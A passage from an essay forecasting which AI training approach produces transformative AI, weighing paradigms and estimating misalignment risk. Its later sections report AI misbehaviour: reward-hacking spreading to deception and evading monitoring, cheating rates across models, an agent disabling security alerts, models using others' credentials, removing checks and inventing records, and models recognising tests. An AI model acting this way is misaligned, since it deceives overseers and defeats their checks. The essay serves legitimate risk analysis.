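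Choosing what to try next is harder to check, because a lab can test an idea on small models thousands of times but can't repeat a frontier training run that often to learn which ideas hold up at full scale. The rejected papers and Epoch's results also point to weaknesses in choosing ideas and interpreting results, which are central to the ability that decides this forecast. AI research is therefore checkable enough to keep B plausible, but not enough to safely assume that RL on checkable tasks will suffice.

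### What each outcome does to B and C

If rubrics succeed, RL could continue after checkable tasks run out, but the resulting system may not count under B. Under the removal test, a system belongs to C if it would fall short without continual learning or tasks that no program can reliably check. A model judge that compares an answer with a known one is close enough to a checker to count under B, but one that decides whether a research proposal is promising is not. If the first automated researcher needs thousands of judgements about whether proposals are promising in training, C wins, even if the training otherwise looks like o3's.

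The illustrative weights were 32% for A, 26% for B, 32% for C and 10% for D. They already include a small penalty for uneven transfer in open models, so the only new evidence is the 2026 record on real work. If a forecaster considers that record 1.2 times as likely under C as under B, and keeps A and D unchanged, B falls to 23% and C rises to 35%. A larger shift would be hard to justify while scores on open-ended work are rising this fast.

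The next table breaks these weights down by what developers might discover by the end of 2028. The probabilities are also illustrative.

| Discovery by the end of 2028 | Probability | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill from checkable tasks carries over to open-ended research | 40% | 34% | 40% | 18% | 8% |
| It carries over only with a lot of training on judged tasks | 35% | 32% | 15% | 45% | 8% |
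| Neither is enough | 25% | 29% | 7% | 48% | 16% |

The weights average 32%, 23%, 35% and 10% over the three rows, as they should. B keeps some weight in the last row because a method that fails by 2028 could still succeed by 2040.

Outsiders may find it hard to tell the first two rows apart, because OpenAI and Alibaba already mix checkable and judged tasks, and no one can tell from a new model's capabilities alone which kind it needed. The clearest evidence would come from a lab that trained two copies of the same base model, one with the judged tasks and one without, and gave both the same research project.

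## Setting the weight for approaches beyond today's training

Several well-known researchers think that neither checkable nor judged tasks will be enough. Giving C and D whatever weight is left over from A and B is the simplest way to include this view, but the weights for C and D then depend only on how optimistic the forecaster is about current methods, not on whether the alternatives work. An alternative deserves weight if it supplies something that today's training can't, and does so before today's training produces transformative AI.

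### Continual learning from deployment

A deployed language model can use whatever is in its context window, but its parameters don't change, so it doesn't carry what it learns into the next session. Patel thinks this matters because models need so much data. By his estimate in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a person takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. Developers can supply that much data for coding, but not for skills that a model can only learn from a few real cases. Serving users takes 30–50% of a lab's compute, and Patel calls it a waste that the models learn nothing from this work.

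The obvious remedy is to keep updating the parameters after release. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. A network stores its knowledge across all its parameters, so adjusting them to fit new material damages what it had already learned. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* contrasts this with the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and separately while the neocortex changes slowly.

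Google Research published a similar method in October 2026, which Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes in detail. While "awake", the model holds new information in fast, temporary components. While "asleep", it takes no input, moves the new information into previously dormant parameters to avoid overwriting old knowledge, and then trains on examples it generates by mixing knowledge from different fields. When the researchers taught it one unfamiliar language after another, it forgot almost nothing, while a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning forgot the earlier languages. The method also worked better than fine-tuning for learning facts from documents.

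Researchers at the University of Illinois and five other universities let a model with 27 billion parameters edit its own parameters directly. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the best edit raised the model's accuracy on new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But the model withdrew its edit at the end of five of the eight reported sessions, and every session started from the original parameters, so the gains did not accumulate. The same article describes GPT-6 Astra raising a small model's score from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of its parameters. Because the change was so small, it seems more likely to have elicited abilities the model already had than to have taught it new ones.

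Researchers outside Google are also interested in the problem. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models and left to found Core Automation, considers continuous learning one of the last missing pieces, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. A transcript attributed to DeepSeek's founder also describes it as central to the company's research, but DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026).

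Anthropic's Sholto Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel expected a first partial version in 2026 and another five to ten years before models learned as well as people do. The published results are much closer to Patel's forecast. They support C by showing that lasting learning is possible in a language model, at least on a small scale, but they don't show that the first automated AI researcher will need it.

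### RL from experience, with little or no human text

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of RL, want to replace most of the human data used in training. Their 2025 paper on an "Era of Experience" predicted that agents would gain superhuman abilities by acting, observing the results and adapting over months or years. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, these agents would also learn an internal simulation to predict the effects of their actions. In a WIRED interview cited by Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver*, Silver calls human data a kind of fossil fuel. In his view, it gave AI a shortcut but will run out, while experience is renewable.

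Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, has no published results yet, so the evidence comes from his earlier work. AlphaZero learned Go from self-play alone and surpassed AlphaGo, which had started by imitating human games. But Go has exact rules and a perfect simulator. For mathematics, DeepMind built AlphaProof from a pretrained language model, and it reached medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It would probably not count as D under the removal test.

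Sutton has since founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must always keep updating its approximations. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton estimates that language models account for roughly a quarter of intelligence and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Oak Lab aims to build a trillion-parameter system that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, but it has shown nothing close to that.

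Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing the idea in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*. They argue that predicting text teaches a model superficial patterns that later RL can't fully undo. They trained one program to play Go on a 9×9 board by RL alone. Others first imitated moves by the top 100 players, then went through RL with a penalty for drifting from what they had learned. The program trained by RL alone won 66% of its games against the program with a penalty of 0.1, and 92% against the one with a penalty of 0.5.

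So most of the handicap came from the penalty. Han and colleagues concede that without one, and with unlimited training, both kinds of program could end up equally good. They keep it because language models trained without it tend to produce gibberish that scores well. But DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved greatly with a penalty of only 0.001, although its reasoning was hard to read. Penalties in Go and mathematics aren't strictly comparable, but a hundredfold difference suggests developers can largely avoid the handicap.

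Their experiment with a language model is less relevant than it looks. A small Qwen model answered 93% of new geometry questions correctly after RL alone, but only 80% when the researchers fine-tuned it on bare answers first. Both versions had already been pretrained on text, so this is evidence against that kind of fine-tuning and not against pretraining. They also tested existing models on an obscure programming language. GPT-4o managed to print two-letter words at most 13% of the time, while o1 managed at least 64%, which is a better advertisement for B than for D. (o1 still almost always failed to sort a list of five elements.)

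Han and colleagues acknowledge that low pass rates make RL from scratch infeasible with a vocabulary of about 40,000 tokens. They propose starting with artificial tasks that use only a few symbols and moving to language later, but leave open which tasks would work and how the skills would transfer.

### World models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, thinks today's models predict the wrong things. At a lecture in Paris in September 2026, covered in Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he again rejected language models as a path to human-like intelligence. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), turns an observation into a compact internal description and predicts the next description rather than every pixel or word. A robot reaching for a cup needs to predict where the cup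 and its gripper will be, but not how the light on the cup will change. The robot can then use these predictions to compare possible actions before choosing one.

Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned mostly from more than a million hours of video. *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026) reports that after researchers added about 62 hours of robot data, the resulting model completed 65–80% of its tasks, which involved picking up and placing unfamiliar objects. That is impressive for so little robot data, although the tests took place in controlled laboratories. In October 2026, LeCun and colleagues proposed a hierarchy of such models, in which the higher levels plan further ahead and set subgoals for the lower ones.

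Another paper from November describes a way for a model to estimate counterfactuals, or what would have happened under a different choice. Suppose a model predicts that a boat will travel 10 metres north, but an unknown current leaves it 3 metres east of that point. To estimate where the boat would have ended up on a westward heading, the model can apply the same 3-metre push and predict 7 metres west instead of 10. In four physics simulators, this kind of correction raised the share of variation that the model explained from 38–46% to 86–96%, according to Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026). Telling a bad decision from bad luck would help any agent that learns from few cases. But the method needs no retraining, and nothing about it seems to rule out combining it with a language model.

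These are real advances, but they are a long way from doing research. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's own circle in May 2026 found JEPA models still brittle. Claude Fable 5.2's results on simulated robot tasks suggest that language models are also starting to handle the kind of physical tasks LeCun's world models are meant for. World models may well matter more for robots than for automating AI research, most of which happens on a computer.

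### Brain-like learning and the "age of research"

Byrnes thinks today's systems lack people's ability to enter an unfamiliar situation and work out what to do. His example, which Patel quotes, is that skilled and enterprising immigrants fit into a new economy straight away, without anyone building a training programme for each task. He expects brain-like AGI that would learn in the same way. Nobody has built such a system, so there are no results to assess. The human brain proves that a suitable learning algorithm exists, but researchers may not find it by 2040.

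A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten summarises a related argument that RL can't turn a system trained by imitation into a continual learner, because such a learner has to learn continually from the start. If the argument is right, much of C's weight should go to D. Google's sleep experiments are modest evidence against it, since they added lasting learning to ordinary language models.

Ilya Sutskever's position is harder to classify. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and described the field as returning from an age of scaling to an age of research, "just with big computers". His company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), has not disclosed how it intends to train a system. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) repeated a rumour about a language model that updates its parameters as it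 reads. Such a model would count as C, but the rumour is unconfirmed and shouldn't change the forecast.

### Whether longer context and more RL will be enough

The main counterargument, which Patel presents fairly, is that better versions of current methods will make new approaches unnecessary. People often say that new employees need six months to become productive. If a model could hold six months of experience in its context window and had learned from RL how to use it, nobody would need to change its parameters.

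The amount of text is no longer an obvious barrier. At Patel's estimate of 2,000 words an hour, six months of full-time work comes to about two million words. In its sleep experiments, Google tested recall with up to ten million tokens. But recalling a fact is much easier than acquiring a skill. Patel also objects that a record that keeps growing with every user would become unmanageable, and that compressing experience into parameters probably helps a model generalise.

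A commenter on his December 2025 essay replied that a company's AI agents could learn collectively even if no single agent did. They could notice which skills they lacked, build RL environments to teach those skills, and train the next version. They might need 1,000 times more data than a person, but tens of thousands of copies would be collecting it. The commenter admits that this wouldn't work for something like winning a war, which nobody can try 1,000 times. It might work well for AI research. Such a system would count as B if the new environments were checkable and developers could have built them without deployment data, and as C otherwise.

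Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, argues instead that pretraining gives models broad but shallow abilities, while RL on checkable tasks gives them strong but narrow ones. Judging by the models of late 2025, he thought neither pretraining nor continual learning would be enough for AGI on its own with the compute available until about 2029–2031. He thought AGI would need some general form of RL, which might mean models applying RL to themselves whenever they needed a new skill. One candidate is to have a model reason before predicting the next word of ordinary text, and reward it for correct predictions. That would make RL as general as pretraining, but it would need far more compute for the same amount of text. Another commenter doubted that it would ever work better than enlarging the model.

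Nesov's assessment of pretraining predates its recovery in 2026 and now looks too confident. His point about continual learning holds up better. A model that remembers everything about its job can still be bad at it, so even complete success at continual learning wouldn't guarantee that C produces transformative AI.

### How often the leading approach loses

History provides one way to put a number on D. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb which holds that something that has lasted t years will probably last about t more. In its usual form, the chance that it ends within the next s years is

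s / (t + s).

Transformers and the language models based on them date from 2017, so t is 9. The chance of an equally important advance is 25% within three years and 50% within nine. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years.

This doesn't translate directly into a weight for D, because a new approach also has to replace language models and mature before they produce transformative AI. Suppose it needs two years to scale up. As an illustration, assume that one in three major advances would not use a pretrained language model, and that two in three of those would outcompete language models.

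| Time until today's approach would succeed | Time left to find a rival | Chance of an advance in that time | Weight for D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2 years | 18% | 4% |
| 10 years | 8 years | 47% | 10% |
| Equal chance of each | | 33% | 7% |

The one-in-three assumption matters most. The essay lists two landmarks since 2017: RL from human feedback and chain-of-thought reasoning. Developers added both to pretrained language models rather than replacing the models. Two cases can't rule out a replacement, but they suggest that the next big idea is more likely to be added to language models than to replace them.

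A longer history gives a similar result. Transformer recounts that hand-coded rules had displaced the perceptron, an early neural network from the late 1950s, by 1971, and that deep learning later displaced the rules. Two displacements in about 68 years imply a 34% chance of at least one more in the next 14 years. Lindy's Law gives a 61% chance of an advance as important as language models in the same 14 years, so the choice of history alone can nearly halve the estimate.

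The essay also argues that labs won't risk a new approach while language models still improve with scale, which lowers the weight for D. If progress stalls, labs will try existing proposals. Most of D's probability therefore comes from cases where A, B and C all disappoint.

### How much money and talent the rivals have

The other way to set the weight is to look at resources. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites The Economist's count of 29 new AI research companies that were founded over two years and had raised $23 billion between them. Funding figures for the three best-known rivals come from Singh and Globes for SSI, Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, for Ineffable, and Tech Times for AMI Labs.

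| Company | Approach | Money raised | Likely candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSI (Sutskever) | Not disclosed | $7–8 billion | C or D |
| Ineffable Intelligence (Silver) | RL from experience | $1.1 billion | D |
| AMI Labs (LeCun) | World models | $1.03 billion | D |

Anthropic has recently spent nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute. At that rate, the $23 billion would last seven months, and the combined funding of Ineffable and AMI Labs would last about three weeks. Some of the 29 companies also work on ordinary language models.

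The rivals are stronger in talent than in funding. Four of the six senior people Ineffable recruited in September had worked with Silver at DeepMind, three of them on AlphaStar, which beat top players at StarCraft II. The rivals' compute is also growing. SSI expects Nvidia's investment to increase its compute tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Ineffable has arranged to use Nvidia's newest chips through Google Cloud (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*).

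Investors' enthusiasm is weak evidence that they expect success. If the first company to reach superintelligence would be worth $1 trillion, a 0.5% chance of being that company would justify Ineffable's $5 billion valuation. But spending is better evidence of who can scale up an idea than of who will have it. A small company could make a discovery that a large one then copies, and Google DeepMind already does its own research on world models. So a weight for D based only on the start-ups' share of spending would be too low.

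### AI-assisted research

Counting past displacements assumes that people will keep doing the research at about the old pace. If AI speeds it up, a new approach could come sooner. In late 2025, Patel found it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build AGI. A commenter replied that automated researchers would only have to speed up ordinary research, which might shorten five to fifteen years of remaining work to one to three.

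Patel (2026) now largely agrees. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he argues that AI research rewards what AI already does well, such as persisting and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. He cites Sholto Douglas's argument that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining known ideas. If other good combinations remain unnoticed, AI might find the next approach without a great conceptual leap.

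But current methods offer the clearest target. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, points out that pretraining loss is extremely easy to verify. He also describes a study he funded, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better architectures did. Most of the improvement in data came from better filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can work on without expertise in other fields. Some targets don't favour any approach, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, but labs have much less practice optimising them.

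Pachocki's forecast supports the same conclusion. He notes how suddenly OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics, and thinks a similar "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. OpenAI adds in a footnote that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. Progress may be slower than in mathematics, because deep learning experiments take longer than checking a proof. If Pachocki is right, AI-assisted research would first strengthen today's training methods. A would gain most, and B would also gain because RL works better on a stronger base model.

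The definition of the event also limits how much AI-assisted research can help D. If the first automated AI researcher invents a brain-like successor, that successor comes too late to count. Only AI that cannot yet fully automate AI research can help a rival approach get there first, and the incumbents have the best access to it.

### New weights for C and D

The weights so far were 32% for A, 23% for B, 35% for C and 10% for D. The base-rate illustration gives D 7%, and the low spending on rivals is a reason not to go much higher, so 8% seems a fair compromise. Forecasters who expect transformative AI within about four years should lower D to around 4%, while those who expect it in the mid-2030s could reasonably keep D at 10%.

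C should also fall slightly, perhaps to 32%. Google's results make lasting learning more feasible, but the argument that an automated AI researcher needs it is now weaker. Even Patel, who still thinks that models lack basic learning abilities, no longer expects this to delay the automation of AI research for long. C keeps most of its weight because it also covers training on judged tasks, and the evidence on those hasn't changed. Of the five points that C and D lose, A might get four and B one, since pretraining is the clearest target for automated research. The illustrative weights are then 36% for A, 24% for B, 32% for C and 8% for D.

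This reduction in C depends on using AI research to stand in for transformative AI. A forecaster who asks instead about AI that can run companies, win lawsuits and do most other jobs should leave C at 35% or raise it, because a system would have to learn those jobs from a few slow, unrepeatable cases.

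## Combining the evidence into weights and a risk estimate

The illustrative weights are now 36% for A (pretraining supplies nearly all the ability), 24% for B (RL on checkable tasks adds abilities), 32% for C (lasting learning or uncheckable tasks) and 8% for D (no pretrained language model). A risk estimate also needs an arrival date for transformative AI, because a later date gives new approaches more time to develop. Finally, it needs the chance that a system from each kind of training is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

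### A race between two rates

Suppose that today's paradigm produces transformative AI at a constant rate of μ a year, and that a new paradigm displaces it at a constant rate of λ a year. A rate of 0.1 means roughly a one-in-ten chance each year. The chance that neither has happened after t years is e^(−(λ+μ)t). Multiplying this by λ and adding up the results over all future times gives the chance that displacement comes first:

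∫₀^∞ λ e^(−(λ+μ)t) dt = λ / (λ + μ)

Forecasters usually give a median date instead of a rate. If the rate is constant, μ is ln 2, or about 0.69, divided by the median wait in years. With λ at 0.1 and a median two years away, μ is about 0.35, and the chance that displacement happens first is 0.1/0.45, or 22%. If the median is fourteen years away, μ falls to 0.05 and the chance rises to 67%.

Choosing λ is harder. A rate of 0.1 is close to what Lindy's Law implies for an advance as important as language models, though not every such advance would displace them. The two displacements in AI's first 68 years or so suggest about 0.03.

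| Median wait for transformative AI | λ = 0.03 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4% | 13% | 22% |
| 2 years | 8% | 22% | 37% |
| 14 years | 38% | 67% | 80% |

These figures assume that a new paradigm is ready on the day someone discovers it. If it needs two years to scale up, the present paradigm has two more years to produce transformative AI first, which multiplies each figure by e^(−2μ). With λ at 0.1, the 22% falls to 11%, but the 67% falls only to 61%.

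The 2040 deadline in the example question lowers the 67% to 42%, assuming that the yearly chance of transformative AI arriving is the same before and after a displacement. With a fourteen-year median, half of the possible arrivals come after 2040, and the deadline excludes these cases, which give a rival the most time. The 22% hardly changes, because with a two-year median almost no arrivals come that late.

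### Forecasts from November 2026

The shortest of the prominent forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which they define roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them think this will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

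Their main reason is METR's finding that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

The group then extrapolated in several ways. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that AI has automated gave late 2027, and extending staff estimates of their own productivity gave mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027.

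The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several depend on the same data from Anthropic. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's progress had truly sped up by anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It also reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. The productivity estimates need particular caution because, according to The Indian Express, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the company's overall progress only doubled.

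Other forecasters expect a somewhat longer wait. thezvi thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is a little under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation hosted by Patel (2026), Erdil disagreed with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project mainly about the "software-only singularity". This is the idea that AI could keep making research more efficient, by many orders of magnitude, with a fixed pool of computing power and little new real-world data. Erdil gave it a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%.

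In the table above, the AI Futures Project belongs roughly in the one-year row, Patel in the two-year row and Erdil in the fourteen-year row. But Erdil's median is for full automation, and AI could replace the best AI researchers well before it replaces everyone else, so fourteen years is probably longer than he would forecast for the example question.

Erdil's views don't fit a constant rate either. According to Patel's summary, he gives about a 20% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029. If that figure and the 2040 median referred to the same event, the event's rate would be about 0.11 a year until 2029 and 0.04 a year afterwards. With λ at 0.1, displacement would then come first 63% of the time instead of 67%, so the constant rate is an acceptable approximation here.

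A forecaster who finds Patel and Erdil equally convincing should average the two results, 22% and 67%, which gives 45%. Averaging the waits first, to get eight years, gives 54% instead, because the formula is nonlinear.

C and D together have 40%, close to the 42% the formula gives for a fourteen-year median and a 2040 deadline, so the current weights suit someone with Erdil's dates. For a forecaster who agrees with the AI Futures Project, the formula gives only 13%. Cutting C and D that far would be too much, because labs already train on judged tasks, and this part of C doesn't have to displace anything. For short timelines, reasonable illustrative weights are 45% for A, 30% for B, 21% for C and 4% for D.

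### When AI speeds up both sides of the race

Constant rates are a simplification because AI is already speeding up AI research. This speedup changes the probability that displacement comes first only if it raises one rate more than the other. If AI doubles both rates, the first event comes sooner, but the probability stays the same. With a two-year median and λ at 0.1, doubling only μ lowers this probability from 22% to 13%, while doubling only λ raises it to 37%.

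This mistake is easy to make because the AI Futures Project's dates include the effect of AI on research, while a λ based on history comes from a time when people did all the research. If AI also made new paradigms arrive 1.7 times as fast, λ would be 0.17 instead of 0.1. The chance of displacement would then be 33% for a two-year median and 20% for a one-year median.

Whether λ rises that much depends on what AI researchers turn out to be good at. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman at the engineering of large GPU systems within a few years. Experiments would become much easier, but Lambert doesn't expect this to make models "dramatically different in nature". On that view, μ should rise more than λ. However, Lambert also thinks good ideas may become more valuable than good execution in software, which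 would help small companies with unusual ideas.

Pachocki forecasts an avalanche of advances in pretraining, which suggests faster change, but those advances would strengthen A rather than displace it. Kokotajlo expects limits such as the need for huge amounts of data to disappear quickly once AI has automated AI research, but that would be too late to count for the example question.

The two rates also affect each other. If today's methods stall, μ falls and labs have more reason to try something else, so λ rises. A new paradigm could shorten the remaining wait. Policy could also link the rates. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes Anthropic's argument that labs slowed by a limit on pretraining could use the time to find better ways to train. The limit would then delay the present paradigm while helping its rivals. The formula is still useful for checking whether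 a forecaster's dates and weights roughly agree, but it can't justify a precise weight.

### Does the kind of training change the risk?

With weights in hand, the chance that the first transformative system is misaligned is

P(misaligned) = Σ wᵢmᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of paradigm i and mᵢ is the chance that a transformative system from that paradigm is misaligned. If mᵢ were the same for every paradigm, the weights would make no difference, since they sum to one. The effort of forecasting the paradigm only pays off for a risk estimate if the mᵢ differ.

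The best reason to think B is riskier than A is that flawed rewards can teach a model to misbehave beyond the tasks it was trained on. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary on Kaplan's post, recounts Anthropic's November 2025 finding that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive and to evade monitoring, including in situations their training had not covered. Developers could treat cheating as a quality problem if it stayed within coding, but because it can spread, a few flawed coding tasks might affect how a model behaves when it has access to a company's systems.

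RL also has a feedback loop that ordinary pretraining lacks. A pretraining dataset stays the same whatever the model does, but in RL a bad habit that is rewarded becomes more common and can then be rewarded more often. This supports Kaplan's warning about pushing labs towards heavier RL.

But developers can reduce this risk considerably. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from the AI security company Gray Swan, which measured how often agents cheated in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time. Models from Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI, Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot cheated at least 10% of the time.

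The more than tenfold difference between developers suggests that m for B depends heavily on who does the RL and how. Gray Swan points out that even the low rates add up. An agent that cheats 0.8% of the time has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent opportunities, and at 4.1% the chance is 98%. But cheating on a task differs from pursuing power over people, so these rates can't be used directly as values of m.

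The evidence on pretraining is mixed. Among four recent Claude models, Kaplan's misalignment score is 16% lower for the model with the largest base than for the one with the smallest, but the score isn't a probability, so m may not have fallen by 16%. All four models also went through extensive RL. The comparison suggests that a larger base model makes later training safer, which helps B as much as A. It doesn't show what happens when a developer applies more RL to the same base model.

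The content of the training text may matter more than the size of the model. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers added synthetic documents about AI to the pretraining data. Documents about aligned AI lowered misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, while documents about misaligned AI raised them noticeably. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. So a developer could lower m for A by choosing the pretraining data carefully. The same data would also help a B system, since it starts from the same kind of base model.

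Pachocki argues that stronger base models are harder to oversee because they can do more reasoning without writing it down. According to IT之家, Kaplan adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what appears in its chain of thought when asked to. A misaligned system from A might therefore be rarer but harder to catch. Kaplan thinks developers can still detect specific misconduct, such as escaping a sandbox or tampering with an evaluation, if they strengthen independent monitoring models as the monitored models grow.

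There is hardly any direct evidence about C and D. A system that keeps learning after release could change after its developer has tested it, so a good result before release would be weaker evidence of how it behaves a year later. A model trained on judged tasks can learn to please the judge. A system in D might never have learned from human text, so researchers couldn't assume that their experience with language models applied to it. These are reasons for caution, but nobody has measured how much risk they add.

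### Tests that models recognise

All these measurements become harder to interpret as models get better at recognising tests. That improvement alone could produce a trend like the one in the Claude scores. Suppose two models each misbehave in 10% of the tests they fail to recognise and never in the ones they do recognise. If the smaller model recognises 10% of tests and the larger one 25%, their measured rates are 9% and 7.5%. The larger model's rate is 17% lower, even though both models behave the same way when they think the situation is real.

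The bias can also make models look less safe than they are. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models with high rates of "metagaming", or reasoning about what an evaluation might be testing for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that this difference depends partly on how a model interprets the test. For example, a model might ignore a warning because it interprets the warning as part of a puzzle.

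Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the scores are more useful for ranking models than for estimating how often one will misbehave. In a risk estimate, the ratio between two values of m therefore has better support than either value, though even the ratio comes from today's models rather than transformative ones.

OpenAI uses two other methods to make up for weak tests. It monitors agents doing real work inside the company, where one agent switched off security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages. It also has AI auditors change tasks and environments in search of misbehaviour. The auditors found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. Monitoring real work avoids some of the artificial cues, but it takes a long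 time to catch rare failures. Auditors find rare failures faster, but because they search for misbehaviour, their findings don't measure how common it is.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how to use this record. Today's models mostly seem to behave well, and the two debated, in part, how much people can infer from this about AIs that greatly outnumber and outthink them. The answer affects every mᵢ, so it matters more to the total than most disagreements about a single paradigm.

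### Applying the weights

For an illustration, let m be 5% for A, 15% for B and 25% for both C and D. The current weights then give

0.36 × 0.05 + 0.24 × 0.15 + 0.32 × 0.25 + 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.154,

or about 15%. With the weights for short timelines, the result is 13%.

The risk estimate for an early arrival is lower because weight moves from C and D to A and B while each mᵢ stays the same. This does not show that an early arrival is safer, because it would also leave less time for safety research, and Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. If the shorter wait raised every mᵢ by about a fifth, the difference would disappear.

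The values for A and B affect the total less than the long argument about them might suggest. A forecaster who finds Pachocki's concerns more convincing than Kaplan's could swap the two values, giving A 15% and B 5%, and the total would rise only from 15.4% to 16.6%. With the original values, moving ten points of weight from A to B would add one point to the total.

The formula also covers only the first transformative system. thezvi notes that if that system helps build its successors, they would probably become more misaligned with each development cycle. Even a 5% chance of introducing a serious flaw in each generation means a 23% chance of at least one over five generations. One of Kaplan's proposals addresses this by having labs delay internal use of a new frontier model before it helps develop the next one.

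### The error from multiplying averages

Policymakers may want to know instead how likely it is that the leading AI will be both dangerously capable and misaligned on a set date, such as the end of 2030. A paradigm can lead on that date without being dangerous yet, so the calculation needs another factor:

Σ wᵢcᵢmᵢ

Here wᵢ is the chance that paradigm i leads on that date, cᵢ is the chance that its best system is then dangerously capable, and mᵢ is the chance that such a system is misaligned. The weights for A to D don't belong in this formula because they are already conditional on a transformative system existing, so multiplying them by cᵢ would count capability twice.

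The next table uses invented values and treats C and D as one group. That group gets the highest c because an approach that overtakes today's training by 2030 would probably do so by being more capable.

| Leading paradigm | w | c | m | w × c × m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (A) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| RL on checkable tasks (B) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| Newer approaches (C and D) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.0675 |
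| Weighted average or total | | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.116 |

The risk is 0.116, or nearly 12%. Multiplying the average chance of dangerous capability, 0.63, by the average chance of misalignment, 0.16, would underestimate it at 0.101.

The shortcut fails because the paradigm most likely to be dangerous is also the one most likely to be misaligned. Newer approaches lead in 30% of all cases but in 43% of the cases where the leading system is dangerous (0.27 out of 0.63). Across all the dangerous cases, the average chance of misalignment is therefore 18.3% instead of 16%, and 0.63 × 0.183 gives the correct 0.116. The shortcut's result is too low by 0.015, which is the covariance of c and m, a measure of how much they rise and fall together.

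Multiplying the averages would overstate the risk if more capable paradigms were safer. Reversing the values of m, so that A gets 0.25 and newer approaches get 0.05, gives a true total of 0.074, while the product of the averages is 0.088. A forecaster can easily make this mistake by multiplying the chance of dangerous AI from one survey by the chance of misalignment from another, because neither figure shows which cases overlap.

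### Which inputs matter most

Changing only the weights shows how much information the averages hide.

| Weights for A, B, and C and D | Correct total | Product of averages |
|---|---|---|
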